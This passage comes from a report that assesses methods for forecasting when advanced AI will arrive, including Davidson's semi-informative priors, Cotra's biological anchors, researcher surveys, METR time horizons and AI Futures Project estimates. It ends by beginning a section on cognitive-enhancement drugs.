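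The formula assumes that success comes eventually if people keep trying, but AGI might be impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 puts the chance that it is impossible at 20 per cent. If AGI is possible and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if AGI is impossible. The failures therefore raise the chance that it is impossible from 20 to only 23 per cent. Allowing for this possibility lowers the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to about 3.2 per cent.

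The same correction is much larger for an optimist. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 67 per cent after the 64 failures, which cuts the estimate from 18 to 5.9 per cent. With a probability of 1/50, the corrected estimate is 7.9 per cent. So someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take about ten years should have been less hopeful in 2020 than someone who had expected it to take about fifty.

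### Choosing the first-trial probability

Almost everything now depends on one number. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes, and he considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
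| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative, though the data are the best |

The first class contributed most. Davidson listed 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine, transport and energy, with a median completion time of 75 years. He argued against giving a serious field only a tiny chance of achieving its central aim within a century if experts regard that aim as feasible. His three figures come from the formula with *n* set to zero. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives about a 3 per cent chance of success within 100 years, 1/300 gives 25 per cent, and 1/50 gives an even chance within 50 years.

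Davidson used the second class to check that the formula's probabilities were not too high. Applied to every ambitious technology now in a laboratory, the formula should not predict an implausible number of revolutionary successes. For ten new projects, a first-trial probability of 1/50 implies about 1.7 successes in the first decade, while 1/300 implies about 0.3, which looks much closer to the historical record. He put little weight on the exact limits he drew from this check, because it is hard to say which projects to count.

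He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. In calendar years, that range gives a probability of 1.5 to 8.9 per cent by 2036.

### Counting effort in place of years

A year in which 50 people work on a problem is a smaller trial than a year in which 50,000 do. If effort is constant, the next 16 years of a 64-year-old field will add a quarter as much work as it has already done. If effort has long been growing continuously at 7 per cent a year, the total work done grows at nearly the same rate. After 16 years, that total will be about e<sup>0.07 × 16</sup>, or 3.07, times its present size, so the next 16 years will add about twice as much work as the field has already done.

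Growth in research effort can greatly change the estimate. If each unit of work is an equal trial and *b* is small compared with the number of past failures, the chance of success is roughly the new effort divided by total effort, past and new. The chance is 20 per cent if effort is constant and 67 per cent if it grows at 7 per cent.

Davidson instead counted each 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years as a trial, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He was unsure even how many digits the required number of researcher-years would have, and he thought trials of equal amounts of work did not reflect that uncertainty. If the total grows by a constant percentage, every year has the same number of trials, and faster growth produces more.

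Davidson took 4.3 per cent a year as the typical growth rate, because the effective number of researchers in the United States grew at that rate between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used about 11 per cent, from a count of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research then contains about 2.6 ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 failures become about 164, the 16 trials to come become about 41, and the formula gives 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or about 8 per cent. The estimate roughly doubles rather than rising by the full factor of 2.6, because faster growth also means more trials have already failed. The growth rate is uncertain. Davidson's sources ranged from 3 to 21 per cent a year, which gives probabilities from about 3 to 11 per cent.

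His third measure was the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far, with each 1 per cent increase counted as a trial. The price of computing was falling and spending was rising fast, which meant there were many trials ahead. He averaged several ways of setting the first-trial probability, some of which relied on rough comparisons with the brain and with evolution, and his central estimate was about 15 per cent. That figure depended heavily on how much developers would spend on the largest single system by 2036, for which he considered both 100 million and 100 billion dollars.

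Davidson then combined the three measures, allowing for some chance that AGI is impossible. He lowered the weight of any version that had given a high probability of success by 2020.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 1956 (weight 85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (weight 20%) or 2000 (80%) |
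| Initial weight on years / researchers / computing / impossible | 50 / 30 / 0 / 20% | 30 / 30 / 30 / 10% | 10 / 40 / 40 / 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These results date from 2021 and are conditional on failure up to the end of 2020, so a planner using them today has to recalculate. In the simplest version, five more failed years leave 11 trials before the end of 2036, and the probability falls from 4.2 per cent to 11/379, or 2.9 per cent. As the method requires, this calculation leaves out all the capabilities AI systems have gained since 2020.

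### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky used Davidson's report to answer people who say that a claim as wild as advanced AI this century needs extraordinarily good arguments. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time, and he disclosed his connection to the report. Davidson had also chosen the year 2036 so that readers could compare his result with a forecast Karnofsky made in 2016.

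Karnofsky thought the reaction was reasonable and tried to make it precise. When someone says their start-up will be the next Google, a listener can point out that almost none of the huge number of start-ups become Google. The claim therefore has a very low starting probability, which the founder has to overcome with evidence. Karnofsky asked whether any comparable fact gives advanced AI a very low starting probability.

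The obvious reason to set a low starting probability for artificial general intelligence is that people have tried to build it for decades and failed. Davidson's central estimates were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky observed that these were not much lower than his own forecasts, and concluded that there is no "enormous burden of proof" on someone who brings further evidence about AI. If so, detailed estimates could deserve attention even if they contain a lot of guesswork.

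Karnofsky also considered other ways to set a starting probability. One begins with his claim that this might be the most important century in history, which very few centuries can be. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries to choose from. Karnofsky replied that this one is visibly unusual, since programmable computers are less than a century old and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Even so, his adjusted starting probability was about 1 in 1,000, which he admitted was still roughly a hundred times lower than the probability he claimed. To people who point to two centuries of steady economic growth, he replied that growth has mostly accelerated over a longer history, although he said the steady recent record made him sceptical that AI would arrive by 2036.

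Karnofsky is right that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given an 82 per cent chance to there being no AGI by 2020. Davidson concluded that a probability below about 5 per cent for AGI by 2036 would have to come mainly from either a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or direct evidence of how far away AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. The lack of success since the 1950s is not enough to justify a figure that low.

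The comparison with the start-up is much weaker, because we can count start-ups and how many become as successful as Google, but nobody has counted the attempts to build something like AGI. The 8 per cent comes from a first-trial probability that Davidson chose by judgement, and a sceptic who chooses 1/3000 instead gets 0.5 per cent in the calendar-year version. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that a low starting probability needs a defence, but not that anyone has defended a moderate one.

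### Disputes over the method

Davidson conceded most of this. He described his choices as highly subjective and thought a reasonable person's first-trial figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. When a reader argued that the hopes of 1956 supported a higher figure, he answered that such a transformative technology has rarely, if ever, come from so little effort. He also acknowledged that he might have set his range too low because he already knew about the 64 years of failure. If so, he counted those failures twice, once in choosing the range and again in the formula.

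Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's report, identifies the choice of reference classes and the adjustments for researchers and computing as the report's most important parts. The guide mistakenly gives Davidson's best first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is his calendar-year estimate for the whole period to 2036. Using 4 per cent as the first-trial probability in the formula would give about 15 per cent by 2036.

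A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that research does not come in clear-cut attempts, so a "first trial" has no sensible probability and gives no information about later ones. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenience. One can start from a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10 per cent chance of success in the first 20 years. If each year is a trial, *b* must then be 180; if each month is, *b* must be 2,160. Both give 6.2 per cent for 2021 to 2036, so the size of the unit doesn't matter. Changing the kind of unit does affect the result. Davidson's central estimate was 4 per cent using years, 8 per cent using researchers and 15 per cent using computing power.

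The formula also makes success more likely in 1957 than in any later year, which is implausible for a technology that needs many separate advances. Davidson tested versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. The extra requirements make early success less likely, so more of the fixed probability falls in later decades. These versions assume that nobody knows how many achievements remain, so someone with good evidence that many remain should use a lower estimate.

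A more serious problem with Davidson's list of 11 successes is that historians remember fields that reached their goals, while many that failed left little trace. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and making gold cheaply from lead. Davidson said he had tried to allow for the bias in his cautious estimate, but nobody knows how large the allowance should be.

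Leaving out forgotten failures could inflate the estimate considerably, as a rough calculation shows. If half of all such projects succeed within 75 years, *b* is 75 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 10 per cent. Now suppose there were two forgotten failures for every remembered project. Only a sixth of all projects then succeed within 75 years, *b* rises to 375, and the chance falls to about 3.5 per cent. A proper list of abandoned goals would probably improve the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

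Davidson's method does not help a planner rank projects of the same age. Suppose laboratories have worked on the memory implant for 15 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, its chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/334, or 6 per cent, and any other project of the same age gets the same figure. Davidson acknowledged that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because his reference classes are too vague to reflect them. To rank projects, a planner has to use the technical evidence that the method excludes by design.

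Academic reviewers raised broader doubts. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a general complaint that imperfect mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, which makes them hard to find. Davidson did publish a tool that lets readers enter their own values for his main inputs. Another reviewer called Davidson's report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. He thought ten clever people would find relevant factors that Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war over a breakthrough. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out such unknowns and said his results were one perspective among several.

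The same reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a 50 per cent chance of heads, yet a cautious person might bet differently on them. He preferred to weight several probability estimates and choose the action with the least weighted regret in the worst case.

Davidson replied with an example about investing in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 units if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 unit either way. Of five equally credible estimates, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing is therefore worth three-fifths of a unit on average, less than the 1 unit from not investing, so the usual rule favors not investing. But wrongly investing loses 1 unit compared with the better choice, while wrongly not investing loses 2, so the reviewer's rule favors investing.

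Davidson had not built decisions into his report but thought further work should do so. The reviewer's rule is awkward for speculative technologies because one alarming estimate with enough weight can decide the matter. A planner who adopts the rule still has to judge which estimates are credible enough to include.

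## Estimating when advanced AI might arrive

Davidson's method deliberately ignores technical evidence about AI, so a planner who wants a better estimate has to look at that evidence too. Forecasters have used this evidence to argue that advanced AI could arrive within decades. They have estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, asked experts when they expect it, and extrapolated from measurements of what AI systems can already do.

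Holden Karnofsky based his 2021 forecast on a survey of AI researchers and a model of computing costs. In *AI Timelines*, he put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He defined it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and mainly had in mind AI that could automate scientific work. The definition is too vague to settle disputes about whether such AI has arrived. He read the survey as implying about 20 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2060, while the model gave more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2055. It is too early to score his forecast, but researchers have since repeated the survey and checked the model's inputs.

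### The computing power of a brain

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, circulated the model in a draft report in 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that many.

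Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She made six comparisons, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Three assume a network with the processing power of a brain and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations (median) | Weight |
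|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Up to about 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | From 17 minutes to 12 days of experience per lesson | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
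| Long-horizon network | From 12 days to 32 years of experience per lesson | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six figures are much too low. She got the highest figure, which is ten trillion times the lowest, by assuming that about 10<sup>21</sup> of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each did as much computing as a nematode worm.

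Cotra answered the second question by extending trends. She assumed that better methods would halve the operations needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She expected spending on a single system to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

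Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model. The model treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, but developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a system a huge number of tries at a task, which some important tasks may not allow. But a breakthrough in design could make most of the computing unnecessary.

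Karnofsky therefore used the model only to set limits. By 2060, developers would be able to afford almost any training run anyone had thought necessary, and they would have had 40 years to remove the other obstacles. He could sympathise with estimates from 25 to 75 per cent for the chance of advanced AI by then, but not with estimates outside that range. This is a reasonable use of the model, but the model does not support the step from "affordable" to "probably built", which is his own judgement.

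Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thought Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 was too cautious. He argued in the comments that there were several routes to AI that could take events out of human control, and that a sceptic had to believe all of them would fail. Karnofsky replied that people could have made the same argument in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo answered that several methods now looked within reach, whereas 15 years earlier the only hope had been an unprecedented breakthrough.

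### What went wrong with the model

Six years later, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, as were those of Davidson, who published an updated version in 2023. But they had expected training methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

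A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times larger. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 21 years, by 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 11, by 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. When John Crox put updated figures into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

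Cotra's efficiency figure came mainly from one study of six image-recognition systems. In that study, the computing needed to match a system from 2012 halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she thought progress on a narrow, easily measured problem would overstate progress on transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement, than on easy ones like the task in the study.

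Another blogger, Nostalgebraist, had complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. His main concern was computer hardware, but the complaint was sound. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model overconfident because it used single values for rates that should have been given as ranges. By 2026, forecasters were giving a range of arrival dates, and Cotra had put the chance of arrival by the middle of that range at less than 10 per cent.

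The anchors could still be wrong even with the growth rate corrected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the computing needed for advanced AI was the hard thing to estimate, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that yet, because no transformative AI exists for anyone to measure how much computing it took to train. The 2030 date therefore still depends on a guess about the brain, although the data about computers has improved.

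### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than advanced AI because it includes physical work. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists the answers as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

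AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results were already 21 months old, so they do not reflect anything AI systems learned to do in 2025 or 2026.

The survey's 50 per cent date for machines doing every task better than people was 2042, but its date for machines taking over every occupation was 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey does not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it. Researchers who had thought the matter through would probably not give both answers, and anyone who quotes only 2042 leaves out the less exciting one.

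The respondents may also not represent the field. The survey went to 19,874 addresses and about 10 per cent replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few staff from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. That probably makes the survey's dates later, since company researchers tend to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the company staff.

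Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at predicting when advanced AI will arrive, since forecasting is a different skill. Karnofsky compared relying on AI researchers for dates to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The researchers have some relevant knowledge, but he saw signs that they had not thought very hard about the question.

A smaller survey from October 2026 supports him. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said AGI already exists, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52 per cent said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of the researchers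 must expect a fundamental breakthrough within five years or think one has already happened.

### Reading a panel's forecast correctly

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, runs a regular panel of AI experts and also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, as Lee (2026) summarises it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the AI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

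This implies a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The 50 per cent chance by that date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the chance of that is 80 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in a later year, when the conditional chance has risen to 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

Even 40 per cent is only approximate, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members, with these invented answers:

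| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the first two columns, 80 and 50 per cent, multiply to 40 per cent, but the median overall chance is 25 per cent. If the same answers were paired differently, the median could be as high as 48 per cent. Only the individual answers would give the exact figure.

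The question asked for the chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists, so a forecaster also has to predict other people's opinions. Similar wording caused a mistake in an earlier report on the panel, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The report, which the institute later corrected, gave a 23 per cent probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone could make that prediction and still be sure that most panellists would choose a slower scenario.

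### Extending a measured trend

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives an AI system the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

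In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. The next system METR measured, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings longer. If each doubling takes four months, AI systems will be able to complete year-long software projects half the time by late 2028. If each takes seven months, they will reach that point in 2030.

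This calculation starts at the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so nobody can easily check whether the trend is continuing. The tasks also come from software work, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability as something METR still needs to understand better.

A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most jobs. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was an hour and a half, about an eighth of Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon. Closing that gap takes three doublings, which adds a year if each takes four months. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI system would complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the public's was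 2037.

### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, uses such measurements to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because coding systems had improved faster than they expected.

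By August, AI Futures Project was less satisfied with time horizons as a basis for forecasts. It is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, which can greatly change the predicted date. The group therefore added two methods. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

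An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the group subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives an automated coder in spring 2028.

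The answer depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. A reader of the update made the more basic objection that speeding up human programmers is no evidence that a company could do without them, because someone who works 20 times faster with AI may still be doing the one part of the job that AI cannot do.

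Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The methods' agreement supports that date less strongly than three independent forecasts would, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The group also said its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects regulation, shortages or voluntary pauses should use later dates.

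These forecasts have moved in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved its author's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. The 2026 updates shifted toward earlier arrival. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the latest of these, a November 2026 AI Futures update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

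### Has AI always been overhyped?

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, whose findings Karnofsky quotes, Open Philanthropy found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs built for narrow commercial uses. This history weakens a common reason for discounting all the forecasts in this section, the belief that experts have been promising human-level AI for 70 years.

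On this account, there was one long period of excessive optimism about human-level AI. That is some evidence against present forecasts, but a series of failed predictions, each made by people who had seen the last one fail, would be much stronger evidence. The study's author guessed that he would have been persuaded at the time by one of the critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but he could not be confident of it.

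Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress, and AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research that year. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

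AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, which was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the highest-profile predictions, and five is a tiny sample. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so his scoring also favours his own view. The two records are compatible if famous people tend to name dates that are too early while most other forecasters underestimate progress. Neither record tests a forecast of AGI itself, because nearly all such forecasts are for future years.

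### Forecasts in late 2026

The dates people quote in public debate often refer to different things. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) contains one of the more careful personal forecasts, with the definition, years and probabilities that an arrival estimate needs.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
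| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

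Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. An AI system could replace the programmers at one company years before it could outperform the best lawyers and accountants, so the estimates in the first and fourth rows could both be right.

Other prominent predictions are harder to use. Lee points out that *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, does define it, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

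In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had said five to ten years in December 2025. He gave no probability, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the technology more seriously. He may still be right, but planners should allow for the possibility that his forecast is partly meant to persuade.

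### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect advanced AI to come late. Their simplest argument is that present systems are unreliable in ways that a longer time horizon may not fix. Hassabis himself lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. Unlike a new employee, who learns from last month's mistakes, an AI system does not automatically learn from new experience. Alexander thinks improvised notes may not adequately replace this kind of learning, and that progress may slow near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists AI's continued trouble running a business among its evidence.

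If unreliability only means that AI needs a few more doublings to reach a higher standard, it delays arrival by a year or two. If it comes from a missing ability, such as learning on the job, extending the present trend is little help in predicting when anyone will develop that ability.

Cost could also delay advanced AI. Developers can improve results by letting a system do more computing on each problem, but they have to pay for that computing every time. An AI system that does a lawyer's work at ten times the lawyer's price would not meet AI Impacts' definition or the Forecasting Research Institute's. The price of a given ability has usually fallen quickly, so cost would more plausibly cause a delay of a few years than one of decades.

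The fastest forecasts also depend on AI speeding up AI research. Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before, which is only 1.8 times faster. Alexander calls the feedback from AI to AI research one of the largest gaps in his own forecast, since nobody knows how fast research goes when there is far more talent than computing power. The feedback could accelerate sharply or die out.

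Weak feedback would remove the reason to expect a sudden acceleration but leave the existing trend in place. That trend has depended on rapid growth in computing power, however, and Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of it around 2028. If that growth slows and AI does not compensate by improving its own methods, the doubling time could lengthen just as systems reach tasks that take people weeks.

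Even after advanced AI exists, it may take a long time to spread. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers were invaluable in most jobs about 20 years before they were used in most jobs, but AI has so far spread faster than they did, and it could do some of the installation work itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap.

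### A planner looking ten to twenty years ahead

For a planner in 2026, ten to twenty years ahead means 2036 to 2046. Alexander forecasts that advanced AI will more likely than not exist by 2036, and gives it about a 75 per cent chance by 2046. The AI Futures Project expects its automated coder well before 2036 unless something slows development down. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect much slower progress, but their forecasts still imply a somewhat less than 40 per cent chance of a more demanding kind of AI by 2046. A twenty-year plan that either leaves out advanced AI or treats its arrival as certain therefore conflicts with all three forecasts.

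The two sides differ more about 2036. Under the fast forecasts, planners have only a few years to prepare, while under the slow ones they are more likely to have time to learn from weaker systems first. The date that matters also depends on the harm. A labour ministry worried about mass unemployment can add some years for the technology to spread, but a security ministry worried about a few people using advanced AI for cyberattacks cannot, because the attackers could do the damage as soon as they had access to it.

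## Estimating when cognitive enhancement might arrive

Planners need a separate arrival estimate for each type of cognitive enhancement, because the types depend on different sciences and are subject to different laws. The term covers stimulant pills that students already take, embryo tests that companies already sell, and memory implants that nobody yet knows how to design. Nordmann's complaint about conflation applies within the category too, because success with a pill is not evidence that an implant will work.

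In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), two well-informed optimists, estimated as a rule of thumb that biomedical methods improved performance on typical test tasks by 10 to 20 per cent. Old-fashioned memory tricks, such as imagining a walk through a building and leaving an object in each room, could improve a narrow skill by 1,000 per cent or more, but they did little for complex everyday tasks. Drugs had smaller effects on a wider range of tasks.

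Their expectations varied greatly by method. They thought drugs would probably improve memory, but doubted that magnetic stimulation of the brain would ever be practical. They expected little from inserting a few favourable genes, since each known variant accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people. They thought healthy people were unlikely to want brain implants in the foreseeable future.

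They argued that so many methods were under study that it was very unlikely that all of them would fail. This is a fair argument that at least one will work to some extent, but it does not help estimate how large the effect will be or when it will come.

### Drugs

The drugs with the most evidence are stimulants developed for patients. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention disorders, and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder of excessive sleepiness. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ.

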